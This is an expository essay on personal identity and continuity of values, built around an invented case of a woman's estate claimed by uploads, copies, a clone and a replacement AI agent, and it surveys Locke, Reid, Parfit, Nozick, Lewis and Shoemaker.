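# Continuity of values and the claims of copies, clones and successors

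## What is being claimed when a copy or successor takes over

An earlier and a later agent have continuity of values when the later agent's values developed from the earlier one's through a chain of causes and changes, and no one replaced them from outside at any step. Values here are what an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting, as shown by its choices and its reasons for them. The relation becomes important when a newcomer takes over what another held and claims to be carrying on the same life or purposes. A copy of a woman's mind might claim this, and so, in a weaker sense, might the new version of a computer system that had been running her affairs. An ordinary heir, such as a nephew who inherits her house, does not. A court, bank or software developer that has to judge such a claim needs a test for it, and continuity of values is one candidate. A stricter test would also require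 the newcomer to share the original's beliefs about what is true, including religious and political doctrine.

Philosophers have long discussed personal identity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* connects the topic with the idea, found in Plato's *Phaedo*, that people might go on existing after they die. Copying a human mind remains imaginary because nobody has done it yet, but AI systems are routinely copied. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems might conceive of themselves, points out that operators can copy them perfectly, run the copies in parallel, pause them for any length of time and roll them back to earlier states.

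### Copies, clones and exact likeness

The original is the person or AI system that held the resources before the takeover. A copy is a being or system made to reproduce the original's psychology or, for an AI, its learned parameters and stored state. An upload is a copy of a human mind running on a computer. A clone is an organism with the original's genome. A genome alone carries no memories or values, so a woman's clone would start life as a baby who knew nothing about her, like a twin sister born decades later. "Successor" is the broadest term, covering anything that comes after the original and claims its place, whether or not it is a copy.

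Even a flawless copy may not be identical to the original in every sense, because "identical" has two meanings. Philosophers call exact likeness qualitative identity, and being one and the same thing numerical identity. *Personal Identity*, a chapter from an introductory textbook published by Broadview Press, illustrates the difference with two new dimes, which are (just about) exactly alike but are still two coins. Numerical identity can also hold without likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a poker that is hot at one time and cold at another but is the same poker throughout.

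Everyday speech blurs the difference between changing and ceasing to exist. People say that someone who has lost her memory or changed her character is "a different person now", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this remark presupposes that she still exists. It describes what sort of person she has become. A copy raises the separate question of whether the original person still exists at all. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a choice between continuing to exist and being destroyed while a perfect double takes your place. The puzzle is what reason you could have for preferring either outcome. An onlooker could not tell them apart, but the person choosing may well think that everything depends on which one happens.

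### Mara and her money

In an invented case, Mara owns 900,000, owes 90,000, and has promised part of her estate to a charity. If she dies in the ordinary way, her creditors take their 90,000, the charity receives its part of the remaining 810,000, and her heirs receive the rest. Five variants of the case change whether and how she ends.

| Variant | What the newcomer has from the original | What makes its claim awkward |
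|---|---|---|
| A scan destroys Mara, and an upload wakes | Her memories and values, including her memory of her passwords | Mara is dead on one view and alive on another |
| A scan leaves Mara unharmed, and a copy wakes | The same | Mara is there to object, and still owns everything |
| A scan destroys Mara, and two copies wake | The same, twice over | Each claims the whole 900,000 |
| Mara dies, and a family raises her genetic clone | Her genome | The child remembers nothing of Mara's life |
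| A developer replaces the AI agent that managed Mara's money with a new version | Access to the accounts, and whatever the developer carried over | The old agent never owned the money |

The destructive scan complicates matters for the charity, even though it looks like the simplest variant. The charity stands to receive part of Mara's estate, but only once she is dead. If the upload is Mara, she hasn't died. She keeps her 900,000 and still owes her 90,000, and the charity has to wait, possibly for as long as the computer runs. If the upload is somebody new, Mara died on the scanning table and the charity can collect. Other people therefore lose something if the upload is accepted as Mara, so they have reason to contest its claim even if they wish it well.

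In the variant with two copies, the copies together claim 1,800,000 from a fortune of 900,000. Philosophers call this case fission, and they disagree about whether one copy, both or neither is Mara.

### Standing, title and control

An upload that wakes with Mara's memories is likely to say something like "I am Mara, and these are my accounts." That sentence combines three claims that each need separate justification: that the upload has moral standing, that it has Mara's rights and debts, and that it may use her money.

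Standing is the status of counting in one's own right, morally or legally. A claim to standing need not depend on any connection to Mara. If the upload can suffer, its suffering matters whether or not it continues anybody, and would matter just as much if engineers had built its mind from scratch. Standing also does not confer a right to inherit. A newborn child counts in her own right but owns none of Mara's money. The clone likewise has standing even though she has no claim on the estate. Her guardians owe her food, schooling and protection because she is a child, and her genome adds nothing to that duty.

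Title is a recognised right to hold a resource, as opposed to merely having it in hand. To own property in its own name, a successor needs enough legal standing for courts to treat it as a possible owner. That makes it eligible to own things in general and gives it no right to Mara's things in particular. (Moral standing does not even guarantee eligibility. Many people think that a dog counts morally, and no dog owns a house.)

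A successor that claims Mara's title *because it is Mara* also takes on what she owed. It cannot consistently claim her deposits as Mara and then refuse her creditors as someone new. It is less clear how far such burdens carry over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which surgeons move one person's brain into another person's head. It lists, among the open questions about the practical importance of identity, whether the resulting person must answer for the past actions of the brain's first owner, the other person, both or neither. A debt of 90,000 is less serious than guilt, but it raises the same kind of question for the creditor.

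Mara could avoid the whole dispute by leaving her money to the upload in her will, if local law lets an upload own property. The upload would then inherit what remains after the creditors and the charity are paid, as a nephew would, and nobody would need to ask whether its values descend from hers. A claim of continuation matters when there is no such gift, or when the copy or successor wants something a gift cannot provide, such as keeping the estate from being opened at all.

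Control is the practical power to use a resource, such as having the key to a house or the password to an account. It comes earlier than title and is much less disputed. A good copy of Mara remembers her passwords, so it controls her accounts from the moment it wakes. In the variant where Mara survives the scan, the copy could empty those accounts within hours, sincerely believing them to be its own, even though the money would still be Mara's.

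Control matters a great deal in digital assets, but there too it is distinct from ownership. *Legal challenges in relation to digital assets* (Gullifer, 2024) gives the example of an asset that A controls, but that A and B each claim to own. If control settled ownership, B would have no claim. The slides also describe an undisputed arrangement in which A gives control to B, who holds the asset on A's behalf. An executor holds an estate in much the same way.

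Control still matters in law, though. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, has drawn up principles for digital assets. The Asian Development Bank's *Key Aspects of the UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law* describes control and proprietary rights in these assets as closely intertwined. Under the principles, only something that a person can control counts as a digital asset, and control may affect an owner's rights. This is a good reason to track who holds an account's passwords, but it falls well short of a rule that whoever holds them owns the account. A copy's access to an account shows that the copying worked, but doesn't prove the copy's claim to it.

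### Three senses of inheriting

Suppose the dispute is about a character trait rather than money. Mara kept her promises, and the charity wants to know whether the upload has inherited that trait. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) separates three things "inherited" can mean: the successor may possess the characteristic, some authority may recognise it as possessing the characteristic, or an authority may authorise it to hold a status or obligation that was attached to the original. Shkrob intends the distinction to cover AI systems, companies, legal successions and biological lineages. The characteristic can be a trait such as honesty or a burden such as a company's legal duty, as long as some arrangement treats it as carrying forward.

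The variants of Mara's case show that a successor can have her values without being answerable for her promise, or the reverse. The copy that wakes while Mara is alive may be as scrupulous as she is, but nobody has made it answerable for her promise, because Mara still is. An upload whose scan lost her scruples might pass a careless examination, and the court would then recognise a trait that the upload lacks. If Mara dies in the ordinary way, the court may appoint her nephew to carry out her promise to the charity, even if he has never kept a promise. His authority does not depend on his resembling her or on anyone believing that he does.

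Shkrob gives the example of two copies that both preserve a disposition, even though a governing arrangement designates only one of them. He also proves that if a description of the copies makes them interchangeable, no rule based only on that description can select one over the other.

Shkrob also separates four things: the property people want to carry forward, which in Mara's case might be her reliability; the stand-in for it that they can track, perhaps a record of what the scan preserved; the rule for deciding which successors qualify; and the decision to treat a particular successor as the bearer. Continuity of values, as a test, belongs with the rules. Shkrob proposes no rule of his own, and his framework is neutral between tests of values, belief and bodily survival. It does establish that evidence about a successor's make-up bears most directly on what the successor possesses. Somebody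 must still explain why having Mara's values should bring recognition as Mara and, separately, why that recognition should entitle the successor to her bank balance.

### When the original is an AI agent

In the last variant the original is itself a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks and uses tools to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Mara's agent paid her bills and moved her savings around. It controlled the 900,000 but never had title to any of it. *The Artificial Self* notes that AI systems "lack recognition as persistent entities with rights", and Mara had not given her money away. The new version therefore cannot acquire title from the old one, however faithfully it continues it. It can take over the old version's access and its authority to act for her.

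It is not obvious what the new version is a version of. An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that fix how it responds, and a developer can copy them exactly. An instance is one running use of a model, with its own context and memory. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, distinguish the two by when each would end. A set of weights ends when those numbers no longer exist anywhere, while an instance ends when its process stops, even if someone has saved its context and replays it. If someone shuts down Mara's agent at night and starts the same weights on another machine in the morning, the weights have survived but the instance has not. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the abstract of a talk at Caltech, argues that people talking to a language model are dealing with something bound to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than with the abstract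 model or the hardware running it. If he is right, the record of Mara's dealings with her agent is a better candidate for "her agent" than the machine is.

Developers also make new versions by different methods, which carry over different things. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. Distillation is training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning preserves the internal representations of the original model, whereas distillation passes on the mapping from inputs to outputs and leaves the student with different internals. Suppose Mara had told the old agent never to buy tobacco shares, and it had reliably refused to. A fine-tuned replacement may keep whatever in the old model produced the refusals, unless the new data trained it away.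 A distilled replacement may have learned to refuse in the situations the teacher's outputs covered, but its behaviour elsewhere is unknown until someone tests it. Shkrob cautions that preserved parameters or dispositions do not determine whether a descendant counts as the continuing entity, and that a changed structure does not by itself show that the earlier entity has ceased to exist.

Mara is alive in this variant, so she can quickly give the new version access and authority by sharing her passwords and telling it to act for her. But she can't make it refuse the tobacco shares for the same reasons the old version did just by telling it to.

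## Whether a copy is the same person

The charity's share of the estate depends on whether the upload that wakes after the destructive scan is Mara. Philosophical accounts of what makes a later person numerically identical to an earlier one disagree about this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no dominant view even of what a person is, although most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have favoured an account based on psychology.

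### Locke on memory, and Reid's officer

The psychological tradition starts with John Locke, who held in the 1690s that a later person is the same as an earlier one if her consciousness "can be extended backwards" to the earlier one's thoughts and actions. Readers usually take this to mean that she remembers them, though scholars are unsure that Locke meant exactly that. He thought it didn't matter which body or soul the consciousness came with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes his example of a person whose consciousness leaves with a severed little finger, in which case the finger would be the self that had cared about the whole body the day before. The same reasoning could extend to an upload on a computer.

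Locke's theory was also about blame. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it picks out who must answer for which actions. He thought punishing someone for a deed she cannot remember was no different from creating her to be miserable, and he noted that the law did not punish a sane man for what he had done while mad. On his view the upload is Mara because it remembers her life, and for the same reason it must answer for what she did.

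In 1785, Thomas Reid found a contradiction in Locke's rule that someone is the same person as an earlier one if and only if he remembers the earlier person's experiences. A boy of ten steals apples from an orchard. At forty, now an officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the theft. At eighty, he is a general who remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the theft. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy. Identity is transitive (if X is Y and Y is Z, then X is Z), so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general doesn't remember the theft, so by Locke's rule he is not the same person as the boy.

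Joseph Butler objected that Locke had things backwards. Because you can only remember your own experiences, a memory may show that you are the person who had the experience, but it cannot make you that person. The upload seems to remember Mara's first day at school, but whether that is a memory or a vivid false impression depends on whether the upload is Mara, which is the question in dispute. Philosophers have answered with quasi-memory. You quasi-remember an experience if somebody had it and it caused your apparent memory in the right way. The upload can therefore quasi-remember Mara's schooldays even if we haven't settled whether it is Mara.

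### Psychological continuity

Memory alone still leaves gaps, such as every night of dreamless sleep. Later philosophers therefore counted other links too. Two times are psychologically connected when mental states at the later time depend causally on mental states at the earlier one. An experience is connected to the later memory of it, an intention to the act that carries it out, and a belief held last year to the same belief now.

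Derek Parfit, the most influential modern writer on the subject, called connectedness strong when there are enough of these direct links. The draft paper *Parfit on Division* says, roughly, that the links over a day are enough if they number at least half the daily average for a normal adult. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so the general is still continuous with the boy by way of the officer. A single link is not enough. If surgeons gave a stranger your memory of walking in Antarctica, the stranger would not become you.

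A good upload would have nearly all of Mara's links, but philosophers disagree about whether a scanner is the right sort of cause. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could move to a new body if a machine copied her brain's mental contents into it, while Peter Unger thinks she could not. Parfit argued against requiring the original brain. In the version of his argument in *Parfit on Division*, a patient named Thelma has diseased brain cells, and surgeons can replace them all with healthy duplicates, either in one operation or in a long series. If survival requires the same brain, the single operation kills her and the series cures her, even though the patient who wakes up at the end has the same new cells in the same places. Parfit found it unbelievable that the order of the insertions could decide whether she lived or died. His argument only partly supports the claim that the upload is Mara,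 because Thelma ends up with a living brain and the upload has a computer.

### Animals and souls

Animalists such as Eric Olson hold that human people are organisms and that an organism lasts as long as its biological life continues. On this view, the destructive scan ends that life, so Mara is dead, and the upload is not Mara, although it has her memories. The upload might still be a person, because animalism is a theory about human people and allows for people who are not animals, such as intelligent robots.

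Animalism fits the ordinary thought that each of us was once a foetus, which had no psychology to be continuous with ours. It also avoids a problem about how many thinkers there are. If Mara is not an animal, there is still an animal with a working brain sitting in her chair, and it seems to be thinking her thoughts, so there would be two thinkers instead of one. The main objection comes from transplants. If surgeons moved Mara's cerebrum (the part of the brain largely responsible for the mind) into another woman's head, most people would expect Mara to wake up in the other body. Animalists have to say that she stays behind without a cerebrum.

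Reid and Butler thought that identity depended on a lasting substance, and many people outside philosophy still believe in a soul of this kind. But nobody could track it. If a soul needs no particular memories or character, Mara's might be replaced every year without her or anyone else noticing. The theory could be true, but a court couldn't use it to decide whether the upload was Mara.

The other accounts do give verdicts on the variants of Mara's case.

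| Account | Upload after a destructive scan | Mara survives the scan and a copy wakes | Genetic clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | Mara | Both pass the test, although they are two | Not Mara |
| Psychological continuity from any cause, with no rival | Mara | Neither is Mara | Not Mara |
| Psychological continuity through the same brain | Not Mara | The woman is Mara and the copy is not | Not Mara |
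| Animalism | Not Mara | The woman is Mara and the copy is not | Not Mara |

The clone is not the same person as the original on any account, including animalism, because a shared genome does not make two organisms one. The strangest result is that, on one account, Mara ceases to exist after a harmless scan, because neither the woman who gets up from the table nor the copy is Mara. Philosophers accept such a result only because the alternative seems to be a contradiction.

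### The fission argument

The contradiction is clearest in the variant where a scan destroys Mara and two copies, A and B, wake up. The argument has four premises.

1. If A alone had woken, A would be Mara, and if B alone had woken, B would be Mara.
2. Whether one of them is Mara does not depend on whether the other wakes.
3. A and B are not each other.
4. Identity is transitive and runs in both directions, so if A is Mara and B is Mara, then A is B.

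If each of two copies would be Mara if it alone woke, and one copy's waking does not affect whether the other is Mara, then both are Mara when both wake. Because identity is transitive, they must also be the same person as each other. But they are clearly two people, so at least one premise must be false.

Someone who thinks that scanning kills people can reject the idea that a lone copy would be Mara. Philosophers therefore usually use a brain transplant in the example instead of a scan. Surgeons sometimes remove an entire cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. In the thought experiment, they transplant each of Mara's hemispheres into a different empty head. If there were only one recipient, that person would have a strong claim to be Mara, even on a theory that requires some of the original brain. Animalists can still reject this claim, because they deny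 that a person goes where her cerebrum goes.

It is hard to deny that the two recipients are different people. Perry (1972) describes a case where one is sitting up thinking of his nurse while the other is lying down thinking of somebody's wife. They could meet and quarrel over which is the original.

One common response is to drop the premise that a rival makes no difference. On the non-branching view, a later person is Mara only if she is psychologically continuous with Mara and nobody else is. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that Mara survives if surgeons save half of her brain and dies if they save both halves. If copying counts as continuity, a technician in another building could also end her existence by running a second upload, without touching the first.

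#### Nozick's closest continuer

Robert Nozick also thought that rivals matter, but not all equally. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he argued that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough and more closely than anything else does.

His example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose three of its twenty members reach Istanbul, keep meeting, and hear in 1943 that all the others are dead. It seems right for them to say that they are the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine other members had reached America and had met there throughout the war. The group in America now looks like the Vienna Circle and the three in Istanbul look like an offshoot, though nothing about the Istanbul meetings has changed.

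Nozick's theory gives believable results when one successor is clearly closer to the original than any other. If Mara survives the scan, she is a closer continuer of her former self than the copy is, since she has the body as well as the mind. If she dies during the scan, a single upload may be her closest continuer. If there are two equally good uploads, neither is Mara, because neither is closer than the other.

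The theory has two weaknesses as a guide to recognition. The first is that a fact unknown to the upload can change who it is. Suppose that an upload has lived as Mara for a year when rescuers find the woman herself alive in a remote hospital. Under the theory, the upload was never Mara, because the woman had survived without its knowledge. That result is tolerable for a discussion group but harder to accept for someone who has been signing Mara's name and visiting her mother. The second weakness is that closeness needs a measure. Nozick conceded, in a passage that the blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) reproduces, that the view does not by itself determine which dimension, or which weighted sum of dimensions, decides closeness. Anyone who thinks that values should decide it would still have to argue for giving them the most weight.

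In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) argues that Nozick's theory is a metaphysical one in which outside facts help determine who somebody is. He rejects the view that Nozick's "person" is a practical label with no deeper fact behind it. It may look like one because whether a copy is the same person can depend on distant rivals.

#### Lewis's two persons

David Lewis kept the rule that rivals make no difference but dropped the assumption that there was only one Mara before the scan. He thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages spread over time. If Mara's stages continue into both A and B, then there were two people all along, who shared every stage up to the scan, like two roads that share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. A was one of these people and B was the other, so nobody has to be identical to two things.

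Lewis hoped this would save the common-sense belief that people who want to survive want their own continued existence. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objected that the continued existence may be someone else's. Suppose A dies an hour after waking and B lives for forty years. Before the scan, A stood in just the right psychological relation to those forty years, but they belong to B. If that relation is all A could want, then A can want no more than someone else's survival. Parfit also thought it odd to count two people today because of what will happen next week. He compared it to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

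Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the split A and B share every thought, so neither can have a private wish to survive. They can share only the weaker wish that at least one of them survives, or the stronger wish that both do. Lewis thought the weaker wish was the important one, and he illustrated it with an imaginary insurance scheme. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis held that anyone who would be fairly well satisfied with this scheme mostly has the weaker wish.

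The upload offers Mara something close to that insurance. But in the variant where Mara survives the scan, Lewis's view oddly implies that the copy existed before the computer started. Mara and the copy were already two people sharing one body when she opened her bank account, so the copy could truthfully say that it had signed the form.

*Parfit on Division* argues, more modestly, that our existing rules for applying the word "same" leave it indeterminate who the survivors are, and that logic does not force anyone to say that the original has ceased to exist. This may well be the most accurate account of how people talk, but it is little help to a bank that has to decide who gets access to the original's account.

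### Parfit's Relation R and the Branch Line

Parfit accepted that neither A nor B would be Mara but denied that this was bad news. She would survive if surgeons saved only one half of her brain, and if they save both, she has the same relation to each recipient that she would have had to one alone. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. Each recipient will carry out her plans and love her friends, so her prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

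Parfit thought that what matters is Relation R, which he defined as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause". He was willing to count any cause as the right kind, so a scanner would do as well as a brain. On this view, Mara has little reason to dread the destructive scan, whether or not the upload is her.

Unlike identity, R comes in degrees, because connectedness weakens over a lifetime. *Parfit on Division* suggests measuring connectedness by dividing the number of direct links between two times by the largest number there could have been. If there could have been 1,000 links between a woman named Mara at thirty and herself at seventy, and there are 400, the degree is 0.4. The links have to be causal, so a stranger who happened to share all her opinions would score zero. Parfit thought that Mara at thirty could rationally care less about herself at seventy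 because the two are less connected. He added that saving for old age would still be just as much in her self-interest, since a person's interests cover her whole life, but that self-interest would be a less important guide to what is rational.

Parfit's hardest test for his own view was the Branch-Line case, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines travelling by teletransporter, a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. One day he uses a new model that leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He can talk by video to his replica, who is healthy and will take over his life. Parfit claimed that even dying while his replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

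Many readers will find that much harder to believe than his claim about two transplants, and his own theory gives them a reason to doubt it. Suppose that Mara is on the Branch Line. The copy has her mind as it was at the scan. If she makes peace with her sister the next day, the copy won't know unless someone tells it. Relation R connects the copy to Mara as she was at the scan, but not to anything she thinks or feels afterwards. She can take comfort that somebody will keep her promises and look after what she cared about. That is a lot to leave behind, but people have long drawn the same sort of comfort from children and pupils without supposing that it would keep them alive.

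Judith Jarvis Thomson used a similar case against the psychological criterion of identity. Nancy steps out of the machine on Earth while a replica of her sets off to work on Mars. If the criterion includes a no-rivals clause, neither woman is Nancy, yet almost everyone would say that the woman on Earth is. *Parfit on Division* adds that we would still say so even if the scan had given her mild amnesia and left the replica with the better memory. The bodily original seems to have a priority that the number of psychological links does not explain. Parfit can reply that this priority concerns identity, and that he never claimed the replica was identical to anyone. But then anyone who bases the upload's claim to the estate on Relation R must explain why a relation that can hold without identity should entitle the upload to Mara's property.

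### From the same person to the same claims

Reid called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". If he was right, once we know whether the upload is Mara, we also know who gets the money, who owes the debts and who deserves the blame. Parfit replaced identity with Relation R, but he too relied mostly on a single relation to answer such questions.

The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks this search for a single foundation is a mistake. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007), he suggested that different practical concerns might relate to identity in different ways. In *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism* (2016), he goes further and argues that the concerns follow various relations of ownership, which make an action, an experience or an injury mine, and that none of these relations need be identity. If five people rob a bank together, the robbery belongs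 to each of them, although no robber is identical to the group.

Shoemaker's account of responsibility bears most closely on values, because it makes an act a person's own only if the parts of their psychology that produced it have survived. Suppose a man drifts into a fugue state, in which his values and will are radically different, and later drifts out again. Because the change is gradual, he is psychologically continuous throughout, but Shoemaker denies that what he did in the fugue is his own doing. If a woman instead loses most of her psychology through a blow to the head but keeps the few values that led her to an earlier act, Shoemaker thinks the act is still hers. On this account, if Mara once forged a signature out of contempt for her business partner, an upload that still has the contempt is responsible for the forgery, even if the scan lost every memory of her childhood.

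Anticipating tomorrow's party seems to require only a properly connected stream of awareness, and a creature with no values could do it. Prudence, or special concern for one's own future, comes closer to requiring full psychological continuity, because it draws on goals and attachments as well as memory.

Compensation can depend on having the same body, even without psychological continuity. In Shoemaker's example, a man, Johann, enters a fugue state and becomes a psychologically unrelated character, Sebastian. If you broke Johann's wrist and later heal Sebastian's, you have compensated for the injury because it is the same wrist. But suppose you had stabbed Johann in the brain, impairing his movement and destroying his lifelong love of cats, and Sebastian now makes his living telling jokes against cats. Repairing the brain would compensate Sebastian for the impaired movement, but it would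 also restore the love of cats and ruin his career. If compensation required identity, Sebastian would have to be the same person as Johann for one part of the treatment but not the other.

Ordinary reactions about property conflict. Shoemaker observes that a woman whose brain injury transforms her psychology still owns her car, which suggests that ownership follows the living body. Olson's discussion of transplants suggests the opposite. He expects that if Prince's cerebrum were put into Cobbler's head, everyone, including the bank, would treat the man who woke up as Prince. But each story has only one plausible claimant, since the injured woman has no rival and Prince's old body has no cerebrum. People may simply be giving the property to the best candidate, much as Nozick would. If so, their reactions are weak evidence about cases where the copy's original is still alive.

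Shoemaker's pluralism has critics. In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) argues, against Shoemaker and Olson, that any view of identity over time has ethical implications. Marya Schechtman looks for unity in a "person-life", the sort of life a human being typically lives within a culture. For example, a mother with severe dementia can no longer reason or plan, but her daughter still loves her as the same mother because their lives are intertwined. Shoemaker sees the appeal of this view but finds it uninformative. He compares it to a father who says "Because he's a dog" whenever he is asked why the family dog barks, sniffs or needs a walk.

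A lawyer would object on more practical grounds that courts need somebody to summon, and that if rights and duties follow different relations, they could end up with different people. Suppose ownership of Mara's property followed her body and her debts followed her values. After the destructive scan, her 900,000 would pass to the charity and her heirs, and the creditors would have to pursue a penniless upload for their 90,000. Anyone with debts and access to a scanner could deliberately use this method to keep their money from creditors.

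This is a strong reason to keep assets and debts together, but a much weaker reason to give everything else to whoever holds them. Ordinary inheritance already separates property from criminal responsibility. Mara's nephew may inherit her money, but no court would send him to prison for her forgery. A court could do the opposite with the upload, holding it responsible for the forgery because it still has the values that led Mara to commit it, while leaving the money to the estate.

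## Continuity of values as a test of who continues

On Shoemaker's account, an upload that keeps the contempt behind Mara's forgery is responsible for the forgery. A test of values would go much further and treat a successor as carrying on the original's life if, and only if, its values descend from the original's in the right way. Either half of this rule can fail on its own. A newcomer with the right values might still be somebody else, and the original might remain herself even after her values change greatly.

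### Descent, likeness and their neighbours

Values can change and still be continuous, as long as the later values developed from the earlier ones. Suppose that at thirty Mara gives money to the hospital where her mother died, and that at seventy she gives it to a hospice, because she has come to think that hospitals handle dying badly. Her later commitment grew out of the earlier one, though someone who compared only her donations at those two ages would find no overlap.

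Comparing values at two dates can also suggest descent where there is none. Suppose a technician erases the values from Mara's scan and installs a standard set that happens to match hers exactly. The upload would have had the same values whatever Mara had cared about. Descent requires the later values to depend on the earlier ones, and a match doesn't prove that they do.

Shared goals are an even weaker relation. In *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), Parfit imagines a replica that inherits his memories and intentions, finishes his masterpiece and cares for his children. A ghostwriter and a nanny could work towards the same goals for wages without valuing what he valued, and would probably stop if they were no longer paid.

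Memory and values can also survive without each other. The upload might remember every gift Mara made but no longer see the point of any of them, while a woman with amnesia might stay generous without knowing that she always had been. Character is harder to separate from values. Some traits, such as shyness or a good sense of humour, affect how a person does things more than what she thinks worth doing. Others, such as honesty, are partly values, since an honest person usually thinks that truth matters.

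Checking a successor for continuity of values involves measuring how many of the original's commitments remain, how large each change was, and where each change came from. A successor can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### How small changes add up

Suppose Mara has 100 commitments, and each revision of her values replaces five of them, chosen at random. The expected share of her original commitments left after *n* revisions is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.49 after 14 revisions. By then she has lost, on average, more than half of her original commitments, although each revision kept 95% of the commitments she had just before it.

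The result depends heavily on the assumption that commitments change at random, because the same rate of change could be much more or much less damaging depending on which commitments change.

| Revisions | Originals left if the same five places keep changing | Originals left if chance decides | Originals left if each revision removes five more originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 95 | 77 | 75 |
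| 10 | 95 | 60 | 50 |
| 14 | 95 | 49 | 30 |
| 20 | 95 | 36 | 0 |

Real people probably fall somewhere between the first two columns, because their tastes change but their deepest commitments tend to last. A series of small revisions doesn't guarantee that those commitments will last, though, and someone who compared each version only with the one before it would find the same 95% every time in all three columns.

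Requiring each version to keep, say, at least half of Mara's original commitments runs into a version of Reid's problem with the forgetful general. If each revision replaces commitments at random, the version after 13 revisions keeps about 51% of the originals and passes, while the version after 14 keeps about 49% and fails. But the fourteenth version is only 13 revisions away from the first, so it passes as a continuation of the first. The rule therefore implies that the fourteenth version continues the first and the first continues Mara, but the fourteenth does not continue Mara.

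A chain of small steps avoids the contradiction because, as with identity, if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. But the chain has no natural limit. After 45 random revisions, fewer than a tenth of Mara's commitments would remain, and the chain would still be intact. Parfit compares such chains with kinship. The birds outside his window are literally his relatives, through a very long line of ancestors, but how close the relation is matters as well as whether it exists. A man who leaves more to his children than to his cousins is not irrational, and neither his cousins nor the birds could demand equal shares on the ground that they are all equally his relatives.

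This is a minor worry for the destructive scan, because only one step separates Mara from her upload and an examiner can compare them directly. It becomes serious when a successor claims to continue an original who lived many revisions ago. Even then, the percentages need careful interpretation, because some commitments matter more than others. A version of Mara that had given up 40 minor preferences would have a better claim than one that had given up only her honesty.

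### The Russian who expected his ideals to fade

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent even if he later begs for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

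His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might see herself as still bound to the young man she married. To do what her husband now wants would be to betray that young man, and her husband cannot acquit her of the betrayal. If she is right, the loss of his values has cost him his authority over the gift. The argument goes roughly like this:

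1. The wife made her promise to the young socialist.
2. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it.
3. The young socialist ceased to exist when his ideals went.
4. So the middle-aged man cannot release her, and without her consent he cannot take back the gift.

#### Whether he could release her

The second premise seems open to a counterexample. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, however hard you beg, your begging doesn't release her, and we needn't suppose that you have become someone else. Parfit answers that addiction clouds judgement. Most people think that someone whose judgement is clear can always waive any promise made to him. The middle-aged Russian is lucid, so his wife can refuse him only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

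The argument then depends on its third premise, which Parfit's own remarks weaken. He treats "successive selves" as a way of talking about weak psychological connections, and says that the phrase does not name a newly discovered kind of thing. The young man and the middle-aged man are still one person, and deciding when to speak of a new self is much like a historian's deciding when to speak of the end of medieval England.

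In his notes, Parfit also separates two uses of "later self". Calling the husband a "later self" can mean only that his connections to the young man are weak, which is the descriptive use, or also that some moral tie has lapsed because they are weak, which is the evaluative use. Parfit admits that he moves from the first use to the second in telling the Russian's story, and says that no sharp line divides them. But the wife's argument needs a reason for the move. The fact that her husband has changed a great deal doesn't show that he has lost the right to release her. If "later self" already means that he has lost it, the third premise assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

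Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, adds that the husband has changed less than the story suggests. He has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to her young husband and not just to "the socialist aspect of him". Beck argues that if some of the young man remains, some of his power to release her remains too, though nobody can say how much.

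#### Whether he could bind his successor

Beck's main objection starts from another principle that Parfit accepts, that nobody can bind someone else by making a promise. Parfit extends this to selves. You can promise to help a friend and all of the friend's later selves, because you can promise to help anyone you like. But if you promise that you and all your own later selves will help, someone could plausibly reply that you can speak only for your present self.

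The Russian hasn't inherited the land yet when he signs. If the man who will inherit it is a different self, the young man is giving away somebody else's land. If he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck concludes that Parfit cannot use the rule about who may release someone from a promise without breaking the rule about whom a promise can bind.

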